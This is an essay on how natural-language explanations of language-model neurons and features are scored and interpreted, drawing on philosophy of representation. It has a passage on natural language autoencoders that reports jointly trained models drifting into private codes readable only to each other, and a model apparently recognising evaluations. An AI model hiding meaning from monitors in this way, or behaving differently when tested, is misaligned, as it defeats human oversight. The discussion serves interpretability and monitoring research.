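A common answer is that a state represents what causes it under normal conditions. If dusk isn't normal, the neuron represents dogs, and its response to the foxes was an error. But we need a reason to call dusk abnormal. We can't say it is abnormal because the neuron responds to foxes by mistake then, since calling that a mistake assumes the neuron represents dogs. We could instead call a condition normal if it was common in the training data, but then the responses to foxes would no longer be errors if a third of the training pictures came from wildlife cameras at dusk. For a language model, it is hard even to say what would correspond to poor light. Misspellings are one candidate, but they are common in the web text used for training.

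*Teleosemantic* theories, which Landau and Keren review, appeal to function instead. A state represents what it is supposed to indicate, and a network's training might determine what its states are supposed to indicate. If engineers trained the network to tell dog breeds apart, and later layers use the neuron to choose a breed, then every fox leads to a wrong answer and counts as an error. If they trained it to warn farmers about animals that kill chickens, dogs and foxes should both trigger a warning, and "dog or fox" is a better reading than "dog". The same activations support different readings in the two networks, so no score based on activations alone could choose correctly in both. This answer accounts for the foxes best of those available, but it requires evidence about the rest of the network that a simulation score doesn't include.

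The easiest answer to automate is a penalty on length, which also prevents explainers from listing every case. But the result then depends on how many foxes happen to be in the test set. Suppose each word lowers the score by 0.05. For the neuron that is active on every dog and every fox, a test set of 90 dogs and 10 foxes gives "dog" 0.94 − 0.05 = 0.89 and "dog or fox" 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, so "dog" wins. With 50 of each, the correlation for "dog" drops to 0.69, so its score is 0.64 and "dog or fox" wins, although the neuron hasn't changed. The penalty also depends on our vocabulary, because anyone who coins a single word for dogs and foxes reduces the penalty on the disjunction from 0.15 to 0.05. Lewis's preference for natural properties was meant to avoid that dependence on language.

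### Humanity and optimism

The American philosopher Richard Grandy thought that charity was the wrong rule even for people. In 1973 he described a guest, Paul, who has just arrived at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. Paul can see a man drinking water from a martini glass, who isn't a philosopher. The only man who really has a martini is a philosopher, but he is out in the garden, where Paul can't see him. Charity seems to favour taking Paul to be talking about the man in the garden, since that makes his statement true. But Paul has no way of knowing about that man. Grandy proposed a *principle of humanity*, under which we interpret people so that their beliefs and desires are connected to each other and to the world much as ours are, even if this means attributing to them a mistake we can explain rather than a true belief we can't.

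This gives a sensible result for the neuron. Foxes look like dogs, so "dog" with ten understandable errors is a good reading. If the ten exceptions had been teapots, nobody could explain them as errors. The neuron would probably be polysemantic, and "dog or teapot" would describe it better. The simulation score is the same in both cases, because ten foxes and ten teapots change the correlation by the same amount.

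But the principle of humanity relies on the interpreter resembling the system. One of Heap and colleagues' random-network features is active on both "audio" and "laid". No person would confuse these words, so the principle favours reading the feature as a disjunction, "audio" or "laid". Yet if the two tokens happened to get similar random vectors, anyone who looks at the vectors can explain the confusion. We could revise the principle to ask which mistakes are explicable given how the network works, instead of which ones we might make ourselves. That seems an improvement, but it requires studying the mechanism before choosing the explanation, and automated explanations were appealing because they offered an easy first step towards understanding the mechanism.

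Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* is a different kind of assumption. In its strong version, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence that has "implicit explanatory knowledge" within some class of complexity. In its weak version, they can understand most of the important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer the principle as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true or defining the class of complexity. They do argue that interpretability research can't succeed unless some version of it is true.

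An interpreter can use the principles of charity and humanity to choose among several readings. Optimism is only the claim that there is a reading we could understand, so it gives no reason to prefer "dog" to "dog or fox", both of which we understand easily. It could be true even if every unit had several equally good explanations. High scores also give optimism little support, because explainers produce short, readable, high-scoring explanations even for the features of a random network, which has no explanatory knowledge and to which optimism therefore doesn't apply. Readable explanations of a trained network would be better evidence for optimism if they covered features that are active on many different tokens, which random networks lack.

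### Charity towards part of a mind

Davidson based the principle of charity on the idea that a belief is about rain partly because of its place among many other beliefs, such as that rain is wet and falls from clouds. If we interpret someone as wrong about nearly all of these things, we lose our grounds for saying that the person has beliefs about rain at all.

These reasons for charity do not apply to a neuron. A neuron has no beliefs that could make its activity be about dogs, and if we conclude that it makes no sense, we lose only an explanation. It is an ordinary hypothesis that some units have no short explanation, and the control network shows what such units look like. An explainer that always returns a phrase can never report that a unit has no short explanation. The principle of humanity does not apply either, because it concerns how beliefs and desires fit together, and a neuron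 has neither.

A network's success might be a reason to interpret its units charitably, but the success of the whole doesn't carry over to every part. A trained model predicts text well, so its parts must together be doing something right. This would explain why charity is reasonable for trained networks and not for random ones, which counts in the argument's favour. But a network that labels 95 per cent of pictures correctly may still contain neurons that contribute nothing, or whose errors other neurons correct.

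The argument therefore supports charity only towards units that we have some reason to think contribute to the network's success. A researcher could test the dog neuron by suppressing its activity and seeing how the network's labels change. If the network stops labelling dogs correctly and also stops labelling the ten foxes as dogs, the researcher has a reason to call the foxes mistakes that doesn't depend on how well "dog" scores as an explanation.

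## 101 features called "plural nouns": the limits of a shared vocabulary

The dog neuron had several candidate explanations. It is also common for one explanation to serve for many units. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted the labels that researchers had written for 722 features of two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. There were only 235 different labels. Of the features, 82.1 per cent shared a label with at least one other, and 101 had the label "plural nouns". (McCann's separate counts for the two models, 470 and 277, add up to more than 722 even without the one duplicate, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

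### How much a label leaves open

McCann measures the ambiguity in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so picking out one of 722 features takes $\log_2 722$, or about 9.5 bits. If $n_a$ of the $N$ features share the label $a$, someone who has read that label still needs $\log_2 n_a$ bits to find the right feature. Averaged over all features, the remaining uncertainty is

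$$H(F\mid A)=\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

where $F$ is the feature and $A$ its label. "Plural nouns" contributes $\frac{101}{722}\times\log_2 101$, or 0.93 bits. All the labels together come to 2.85 bits, about the same as a choice among seven features. A label therefore supplies 70 per cent of the information needed to identify its feature, and a single label accounts for a third of the shortfall.

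Labels were likely to repeat in this collection. Thirteen of the fifteen most common are about singular and plural, and the other two are "he" and "she". A shared label can't identify a single feature, but index numbers already do that, so the missing information matters only if the labels leave out real differences between features.

The researchers added notes to 70 features. The notes on various "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific writing, several languages, and predicting "are" or "were". More than half of the notes contain a hedge such as "mostly" or "except". McCann's count ignores the notes, so it understates what the researchers knew, but a pipeline that keeps only a short label loses the same information.

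In other cases a shared label may be harmless, as McCann acknowledges. The 101 features come from 18 places in the two models, and a model may well represent plurality in several layers. That can't explain the ten features labelled "she", which all come from one place, but they may be duplicates. Zhang and Wang argue that each concept should ideally have exactly one feature, and they look for duplicates by checking whether two features have nearly identical directions. If the ten "she" features did, the autoencoder would be at fault, and the label would be correct for all of them.

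### Telling a feature from its neighbours

McCann proves that detection scores can't reveal a shared label. If two features are active on exactly the same test excerpts and have the same explanation, they get the same score, because the score depends on nothing else. The proof is correct, but its condition is very strong. Suppose one feature is active on all plural nouns and another only on plural nouns in algebra. The proof doesn't apply, because they are active on different excerpts. "Plural nouns" is also wrong about the algebra feature wherever a plural noun occurs outside algebra, and enough such excerpts would lower that feature's score. If "plural nouns" described exactly when each feature is active, the two would be active on the same texts and could differ only in strength, location or effect. Most harmful collisions therefore come from explanations that are too broad, the same fault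 as in "the years 2000 and 2001".

McCann's more useful contribution is a way to find the excerpts that expose this fault. The *discrimination score* of an explanation $E$ for a feature $f$ uses the $k$ features whose activity overlaps most with that of $f$. For each such neighbour $g$, the test draws a text $t^+$ that activates $f$ but not $g$, and a text $t^-$ that activates $g$ but not $f$. A language model $J$ reads the explanation and estimates how likely each text is to activate the feature. The score is the share of pairs that it ranks correctly:

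$$S_{\text{disc}}(f,E)=\frac1k\sum_g \Pr\big[J(t^+,E)>J(t^-,E)\big]$$

If $f$ is active on plural nouns in algebra and $g$ on plural nouns in biology, the judge can't use the explanation "plural nouns" to choose between their texts, so it scores about 0.5. "Plural nouns in algebra" should score close to 1. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the judge reads 64 texts per feature.

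McCann defines this score but has not yet run it. The score is undefined for two features that are always active together, because the required texts don't exist. It can separate "hot drinks" from "drinks that contain caffeine" only if a neighbour is active on something like cola. Dividing the detection score by the number of features that share the label would take less computation, but it is hard to defend. It would cut a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to 0.009, although the other hundred features don't make the label less accurate, and an explainer could avoid the penalty by writing "nouns in the plural".

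People wrote all 235 labels. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide at least as often, because explainers are given less evidence and the usual scores don't penalise collisions. This is plausible but untested, and machine explanations are often longer, like the earlier "references to physical body parts or objects held in the hand", so exact repeats may be rarer even if the content overlaps just as much.

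### Vague wording

Longer explanations can still be unclear. According to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, more than 30 per cent of GPT-4's explanations for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to". One explanation is "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover all Italian food or only what goes on a pizza. Another is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should be active on question marks. Each can be read in two ways. The simulator's predictions have to follow one reading, and someone who later relies on the explanation may assume the other.

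Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language. This would work well for spelling patterns, since a line of code can specify words that begin with "an". But code would be a poor fit for "geographical locations, particularly related to Shanghai", because the program would need either a very long list or a language model to judge each case, and using a language model would make the explanation vague again.

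### Grue

Clearer wording doesn't help if the explainer never proposes the right concept. Explainers and simulators learned their concepts from human text, so an explainer is unlikely to propose a reading that people have no use for, and a reading that isn't proposed is never scored. Mistakes that the two models share can also raise a score. If a neuron is active on salmon, trout and whales, and both models classify whales as fish, the explanation "fish" will score perfectly, but a reader who knows that whales are mammals will expect the neuron to be inactive on them. Using two different models, the remedy mentioned earlier, helps less if both learned from much the same text.

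In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented "grue", a concept that people have no use for. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", although the two imply different colors for the remaining emeralds. Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, and otherwise green) would have to mention the date to define "green".

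A neuron could work this way. Suppose it is active on the word "green" in texts from before 2020 and on the word "blue" in later texts. Considering only those two words, let $g$ be 1 for "green" and 0 for "blue", let $d$ be 1 for later texts and 0 for earlier ones, and let $u$ be the neuron's activation. Then

$$u=g\oplus d \qquad\text{and}\qquad g=u\oplus d$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. The two formulas have the same form. In our terms the neuron's pattern is gerrymandered, a patchwork like an electoral district with contrived borders. In a network that stores $u$ and $d$, "green" is the patchwork. A later neuron can read $u$ with a single weight, but no weighted sum of $u$ and $d$ gives $g$, which equals $u+d-2ud$ and so requires multiplication.

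If all the test excerpts come from before 2020, "green" will get a perfect score. If half are later, and "green" and "blue" are equally rare, "green" will score about 0.5 and "green or blue" about 0.71, so an explainer that tries only familiar concepts will choose "green or blue". The true rule is easy to state in English, but an explainer would find it only if something prompted it to check the dates.

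Lewis's preference for natural properties would favour "green" over "grue" whenever the two tie, but it is unclear to whom a property has to be natural. Lewis held that naturalness is objective. Goodman thought "green" deserves our trust because people have long used it successfully in predictions, which makes the preference depend on a community's habits. Neither answer fits a claim about what a neuron contributes to a network. Here the relevant properties are the ones that later layers can read easily, which in the example means grue.

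This standard has its own difficulty, because a network may have no single list of basic properties. Delisle and Tan found that different autoencoders trained on the same model share only some of their features. A pattern that is one feature in one autoencoder may also be a combination of several in another. Still, the standard can make sense of some odd cases. The feature that was active on "InThe" and on the Italian *nel* and *nella* has a simple property in common across its tokens, since each combines "in" and "the". That property is simple for a system that processes tokens, even though the feature looks like a mixture of languages.

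### Several descriptions per unit

An explainer can cover an awkward pattern with several ordinary phrases. *NeuronScope* has GPT-4o draft broad explanations of a neuron and split them into single conditions. The system then groups conditions with similar meanings and rewrites one description per group up to five times, keeping the versions with the best simulation scores. Neurons in the Gemma and Qwen models it studied got a little over two descriptions on average, and those in Llama 3.1 8B got about five. Rewriting raised average scores by 0.05 to 0.10 over the same system without it. The paper compares the system with another method only through examples.

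The number of descriptions a neuron gets depends on our concepts as well as on the neuron. One Llama neuron was described as responding to three groups of text: common words with deliberate misspellings, irregular strings of letters, and long runs of vowels or consonants. A tokeniser probably splits all of these into unusual pieces, so the neuron may be responding to one property that we would describe as three.

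Several descriptions of one neuron can also be competing accounts of a single meaning. For another Llama neuron, the system produced "the token 'Rolla'", the names of towns linked to notable institutions, and the names of populated places anywhere in the world. Each description covers more than the one before, and only the third implies that an undistinguished village would activate the neuron. The older method's explanation of this neuron listed eight American towns, including Rolla, Pullman and Orono. All eight have universities, but neither method proposed "American college towns". When descriptions nest like this, the next step should be to test the neuron on places that only some of them cover, instead of publishing all three.

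### New words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for concepts that machines have and people lack. Their best example is from chess, where Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, for concepts missing from human play and taught some of them to four leading grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues also want new words for machine concepts that seem familiar. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron, later known as the "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Calling its concept *sentiment_M*, with M for machine, would remind researchers that it may differ systematically from the human concept.

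They tried the idea by learning an embedding for a new word without changing the model's weights. One such word stood for responses that a model itself rates as good. A prompt can combine the word with ordinary English, which is an advantage over a numbered feature.

Coining a word doesn't fix its meaning, however. Someone who learns *sentiment_M* from examples faces Goodman's problem, because the examples fit many concepts that differ on later cases. A good test is whether people who have learned the word can predict the neuron's activity on new text better than people who have only the word "sentiment". A simulator would also need to learn the word before it could score an explanation that contains it.

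A penalty on length also fails if new words can be invented freely, because any pattern can then be given a single word, as dogs and foxes were. Hewitt and colleagues point out that words survive in a language when they are general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. By that standard, a word for one neuron's pattern would be worth having if the same pattern turned up in other units or helped to predict the model's behaviour.

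### Explainers that read activations

Explainers usually see only text and one unit's activations on it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes models that learned to explain their own features directly, and generally did so better than a different model did. This suggests that access to the same internal representations helps somewhat. But their training examples came from existing interpretability techniques, so they could also have learned the familiar vocabulary and its mistakes.

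*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that uses no labelled examples in the main stage of training. Each system consists of two copies of a language model. The *verbalizer* receives all of a layer's activations at one token and writes a short text. The *reconstructor* tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, and the systems reached an explained variance of 0.6 to 0.8. The verbalizer's output describes the state of a whole layer at one token, whereas an ordinary explanation describes one unit across many texts.

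This goal doesn't require the text to mean what it appears to mean. Bills and colleagues similarly worried in 2023 that explanations might help the simulator through a private code that people couldn't read. Atkinson and Feucht report that Bills's team checked this and found that human raters also preferred the explanations with higher scores. That makes a private code less likely, but human raters can't reveal a bias towards human concepts, since they share it. The risk of a code was also small in 2023 because OpenAI had not trained the explainer and simulator together to raise the score.

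Anthropic trained the two parts together, and in some early runs the text turned into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and then penalising the verbalizer for drifting from the summaries' style. Afterwards, paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. The reconstructions would have become much worse if the texts had been a code that depended on exact wording.

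A code that exchanged the meanings of words might survive translation. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that reconstruction can't rule one out. Let $V$ be the verbalizer, $R$ the reconstructor and $\sigma$ any one-to-one relabelling of texts, such as swapping "rabbit" and "mouse". If the verbalizer's output goes through $\sigma$ and the reconstructor first undoes it, the result is

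$$(R\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ V)=R\circ V$$

The rebuilt activations are the same, so the score is too, but anyone reading the text will think of the wrong animal. One check is to give the text to a reconstructor that never trained with this verbalizer. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares scores from a co-trained and an independent reconstructor. Denamganaï found signs of private conventions in the system for Gemma-3-12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

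Even without a code, the texts were poor at separating close rivals. Denamganaï gave a language model, acting as judge, one true account of a conversation and eight false ones that differed from it in one or two details. Scores were scaled so that 0 per cent matched the judge's performance with mismatched evidence and 100 per cent was perfect. When the judge read the verbalizer's text, it scored 12 per cent for Qwen and about 25 per cent for Gemma, compared with at least 92 per cent when it read the conversation itself. The systems did much better at showing which conversation an account belonged to, scoring 58 to 74 per cent for Qwen. The texts were informative about the topic but unreliable about details, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found.

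Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, draw a similar distinction between identifying a state and describing it correctly. Anthropic's system often described Claude Opus 4.6 as suspecting a test. It did so more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a state which merely tracks artificial-looking prompts would change in the same way. Another Anthropic experiment partly addresses this objection. Researchers shifted the model's activations in a direction derived from a prompt that openly announced a test, and the descriptions then mentioned testing more often. The descriptions therefore respond to information about testing, though artificial-looking prompts might produce the same words.

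The remedy for private codes also brings back the bias towards human concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that the initial summaries introduce unknown biases, and that some information in a network may be impossible to put into words. Denamganaï cites a system that started from implausible explanations and reached nearly the same explained variance as the standard one (0.68 against 0.70), but judges found only 0.7 per cent of its claims plausible, against 7.6 per cent. Keeping a verbalizer close to ordinary English makes it readable but is likely to limit it to familiar concepts, whereas letting it drift might allow it to express unfamiliar ones in words that people misread.

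### Whether models converge on our concepts

All of this matters less if models end up with roughly our concepts, and there is some evidence that they do. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit theme in the verbalizer's text to a mouse theme, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own. About half the time, the couplet then ended with "mouse" or "house", so the English words must have picked out something that the model used.

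Huh and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they improve. They found that better language models agreed more with vision models about which items are similar. But the agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and models that agree with each other may still disagree with us.

Hewitt and colleagues reject the idea that larger models will converge on human concepts. They point out that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response, which is hard to explain if the model sorts prompts as we do. They also expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass us, and cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that surprised experts and helped it win the game.

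The board-game evidence is weaker for language models than it looks, because AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, while language models learned from text in which people constantly use "green" and use "grue" only in philosophy. Training on human text is a good reason to expect familiar concepts where that text provides plenty of examples. It is a much weaker reason to expect them on unusual inputs, where two concepts that agree on ordinary text can differ. A model's odd response to a meaningless word may be an example of this.

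## The frog's fly detector: what a unit responds to and what it is used for

Philosophers have argued for decades about what one type of fibre in the frog's optic nerve detects. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and three colleagues published recordings from single optic nerve fibres in frogs. Fibres of this type were most active when a small dark object moved through part of the frog's field of view. They stayed inactive when the researchers moved a photograph of the natural habitat in front of the frog, but became active when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph. Frogs snap at such objects, and will starve surrounded by flies that don't move. In a pond almost everything small, dark and moving is an edible insect, so "small dark moving thing", "fly" and "food" all fit the fibres' activity.

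An experimenter can separate these descriptions by flicking a lead pellet past the frog. The fibre becomes active and the frog swallows the pellet. The activity was correct if it represents a small dark moving thing and mistaken if it represents food, but the experiment doesn't show which it represents. This is the disjunction problem in a living animal. Three philosophers have answered it differently, although they all appeal to the detector's function.

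### What the detector is for

Fred Dretske held that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. In the pond, the fibre's activity indicates both small dark moving things and food, so its function could be to indicate either. Dretske accepted in 1986 that the function of very simple detectors is unsettled in this way, but thought that learning could settle it. If a frog could also learn to snap at buzzing sounds and certain smells, food would be common to all the occasions on which it snapped, but no single look, sound or smell would be.

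Ruth Millikan looks at the systems that use the signal, here the tongue and the stomach. Ancestral frogs benefited from snapping only when they caught something nutritious, so she concludes that the activity represents food and is in error when a pellet triggers it. Karen Neander asks what the visual system itself is supposed to respond to. That system is working properly when it responds to a pellet, but not when nerve damage makes it respond to snails. On her account the activity represents a small dark moving thing, so it is accurate when a pellet triggers it.

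These theorists disagree even though they can all tell coinciding properties apart by what each one causes. Elliott Sober's standard illustration is a toy that sorts balls through holes of decreasing size. If the smallest balls are all green, only green balls reach the bottom, but the toy selects for size and not for colour. For the frog, this test rules out many odd candidates but leaves two. Being dark and moving made the fibre active, and being nutritious kept the frog alive. Both properties contributed to the frog's evolution at different points in the same causal chain, and Neander and Millikan choose different points.

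### Training in place of evolution

Suppose a language model is trained on text in which every full stop ends a sentence, with no abbreviations or decimals. One neuron is active on each full stop, and later layers use its activity to predict a capital letter. Full stops and ends of sentences coincide throughout the training text, as dark specks and food do in the pond. The phrase "approx. five" corresponds to the pellet, because its full stop doesn't end a sentence.

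Training adjusts the neuron's incoming weights $w$ to reduce the model's total prediction error $L$. Let $h_t$ be the list of numbers that reaches the neuron at token $t$, and let its activation be $a_t=g(z_t)$, with $z_t=w\cdot h_t+b$. The size and direction of the adjustment depend on

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\sum_t \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_t}\;g'(z_t)\;h_t$$

The first factor measures how a change in the neuron's activation would affect the error, which depends on what later layers do with that activation. The last factor is what the neuron receives. Millikan's approach focuses on the first and Neander's on the last, and the weights depend on their product. The sum covers only the training text. "Approx. five" never appeared there, so it had no influence on the weights. Any fact about how the neuron ought to respond to it would have to come from somewhere else.

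Training is in some ways a better basis for assigning functions than evolution. It adjusts each weight according to that weight's own effect on the error, whereas natural selection acts on whole animals. Researchers can also save copies of a network throughout training and examine its history directly. But a neuron may be left over from the network's random starting weights because changing it would not have reduced the error. The features of a sparse autoencoder also have a separate history, since the autoencoder is trained to rebuild activations from a few parts, not to predict text. If history fixes function, a feature's function is to help with the rebuilding. It may or may not also pick out something that the language model's own training selected.

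We also have to decide whose purposes count. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe an imaginary network called SmartCredit that gives a customer, Lucie, a credit score of 550. Its programmers trained it on millions of old cases to match human assessors' scores. With different training data, the same program could have ended up assessing political affiliation, so its history is a good reason to connect the 550 with credit. But the bank wanted to know how creditworthy Lucie is, while training rewarded the network for predicting what an assessor would have said about her. The training cases can't separate the two, because the assessor's score counted as correct even when the assessor was wrong. Lucie also points to a neuron in the middle of the network and asks what its output, 13,483, means. The bank first replies that only the whole network's result means anything.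 That reply may be hasty, but nobody scored the neuron during training, so any function it has must come from its contribution to the final score.

Davidson raised a more general difficulty with Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person that lightning happens to create in a swamp. As Landau and Keren explain, theories based on evolutionary history imply that Swampman's internal states represent nothing, although he behaves exactly like the original. Nicholas Shea replies that Swampman's states would come to represent things once he had learned from the results of his actions. This reply fits trained networks, which have learned but not evolved. It is less helpful if a random number generator happens to produce the same weights as a trained network and nobody trains them further. The two networks would match in every activation and every response to intervention, so no experiment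 on them could show that only one represents anything.

### Information and use

Chalmers sorts most theories of what internal states represent by two principles. *Information* principles concern what is upstream of a state: it represents cats if it correlates with cats under the right conditions, which may be those of evolution or training. *Use* principles concern what is downstream: a state represents cats if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at cats. Information seems to work well for perception, but use works better for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Philosophers increasingly combine the two, and Harding's three conditions, described earlier, include both. Chalmers regards the third condition, the possibility of misrepresentation, as a test that a theory must pass rather than part of what determines what a state represents.

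An experiment with the board game Othello shows the two kinds of evidence supporting each other. As Chalmers describes it, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the game and found patterns in its activations that correlated with the state of the board, so the activations carried information about the board. When they changed the pattern for a black tile on square e4 to the pattern for a white one, the network's moves became more suitable for a board with a white tile there. So the network was using the pattern as a record of the board.

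The activity and the effect of Anthropic's best-known feature suggest slightly different explanations. This Claude 3 Sonnet feature, one of 34 million in the study's largest autoencoder, is active mainly on text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, but it can also be active on other bridges. When researchers amplified it, the model talked obsessively about the Golden Gate Bridge. Changing activations to influence a model's output is called *steering*. The feature's effect makes "the Golden Gate Bridge" the natural explanation, while its activity suggests "bridges, especially the Golden Gate".

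Simulation, detection and fuzzing scores measure only information. One of the limitations listed by Bills and colleagues is that their explanations cover a neuron's response to text and leave out its downstream effects. Their ablation scoring, which puts the simulated activations back into the network, may look like an exception. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula as

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x,\,n=s(x)),\;m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x,\,n=\mu),\;m(x)\big)\big]}$$

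Here $m(x)$ is the network's normal output on text $x$, $s(x)$ is the list of simulated activations for neuron $n$, and $\mu$ is the neuron's average activation. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when two sets of output probabilities are identical. If replacing the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones changes the output by 0.002 on average, and replacing them with $\mu$ changes it by 0.010, the score is 1 − 0.002/0.010 = 0.8.

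This improves on correlation in one respect, because a wrong prediction lowers the score more where the neuron has more effect on the output. But the explanation "full stops" could still score 1 without mentioning capitals or sentence counts. Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation anyway, because it took less compute and seemed a reasonable substitute.

### Swapping a neuron's value between prompts

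*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* directly tested what neurons are used for. A model should continue "The year after 2000 is" with 2001 and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. In an *interchange intervention*, the researchers run the second prompt while giving a neuron the value it had on the first. If that neuron carries the year to later layers, the model should now answer 2001. The researchers measured the share of prompt pairs for which the answer changed as predicted.

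They made 256 pairs of prompts for each task, using only prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly without interference. The tasks involved numbers, verbs, places, people's names, expressions of time and plurals. In one, the model had to continue "Alice didn't come because" with "she". For each concept, they ranked neurons in three ways: by how well GPT-4's explanations connected them with the concept, by how closely their activations matched the relevant words, and at random. They then swapped the values of the top 1 per cent, the top 6 per cent and so on, up to whole layers.

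Neurons chosen by GPT-4's explanations did about as well as random ones on most tasks. Those with explanations about numbers did better than random, but far worse than neurons chosen by matching activations. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons that matched best accounted for 80 per cent of the layer's effect.

The matching method succeeded using only activations, so in these tasks the information a neuron carried was a good guide to how the model used it. The method had an advantage, because the researchers ranked the neurons on the test prompts, while GPT-4 had seen only general text. But that can't explain why the explanations did no better than chance. A more likely reason is that many of them were wrong about when the neurons were active, as the same researchers' audit had found. Some were also too vague to identify what a neuron was used for. Huang and colleagues point out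 that "numerical values" would describe both an early neuron that detects a number and a later one that compares two numbers.

They found no task in which changing a single neuron produced the predicted answer. That is weaker evidence against single neurons than it seems, because the test counts only complete changes of answer. Suppose the model's score for "2024" is 8 points higher than its score for "2001" on one prompt and 8 points lower on the other, and that 400 neurons contribute equally to this difference. If their contributions simply add up, swapping $k$ of them leaves a lead of

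$$8-\frac{16k}{400}$$

The answer changes only when $k$ exceeds 200. Swapping one neuron reduces the lead by 0.04 and counts as a failure, even though that neuron contributes its full share. Measuring the change in the lead would reveal this effect. But if 400 neurons share a job, explaining each one separately, as "years" for example, misrepresents how the network does it, and explaining the group would be more useful.

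### Descriptions built from outputs

If effects matter, an explainer could start from them. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on text about business and financial competition. Amplifying it makes the model produce words about war. Neither observation fully describes the feature, but together they suggest that it promotes "war" in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

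They tried two ways of collecting evidence about outputs. *Vocabulary projection* takes the feature's direction $v$ and calculates

$$\ell=W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

where LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns its internal state into a score for each token. The tokens with the highest values in $\ell$ are those that the direction promotes most. *Token change* amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 random passages and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases GPT-4o mini turned the list of tokens into a description.

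Each description was tested in two ways. For the input test, a model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. For the output test, a judge saw three sets of text from the model under study: one produced with this feature amplified, and two produced with a different random feature amplified in each. The judge picked the set that best matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. These are the percentages of descriptions that passed for Gemma-2-2B, using features of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results.

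| Evidence given to the explainer | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| most strongly activating text | 56.6 | 49.2 |
| vocabulary projection | 50.1 | 56.5 |
| token change | 44.7 | 54.9 |
| all of these together | 66.6 | 64.9 |

The contrast was sharper for ordinary neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The research group Transluce had written several descriptions of each neuron from activating text and kept the one with the best simulation score. The chosen descriptions passed the input test 89.8 per cent of the time but the output test only 39 per cent, not far above guessing. The neurons' effects were hard to describe by any method, but the result still shows that a good simulation score reveals little about what a neuron is used for.

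Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two were similar for 41 per cent of the features. For 23 per cent they covered different aspects that made sense together, for another 23 per cent the output description was more general, and for 13 per cent there was no clear connection. One feature was active on political events and milestones but promoted words for days, weeks and months. Such descriptions can both be correct, because a unit can respond to one thing and promote another. They conflict only when a short label such as "the politics feature" doesn't specify which is meant.

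A feature's effect on the output can also help find inputs that activate it. Some features seem dead because nothing in a large dataset activates them. The researchers took 1,850 such features and wrote new prompts using the tokens each one promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62 per cent of the features from the running total and 9 per cent of those from within layers. In most successful cases, the prompt was a single token after the marker that opens a text. These features had seemed dead because the dataset undersampled the inputs that activate them.

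The output test has the same weakness as comparison with a shuffled explanation. "War" and "military conflict" would both beat descriptions of two random features, so the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The researchers also didn't distinguish between promoting a concept and suppressing it, which would matter greatly to anyone using the feature to steer a model.

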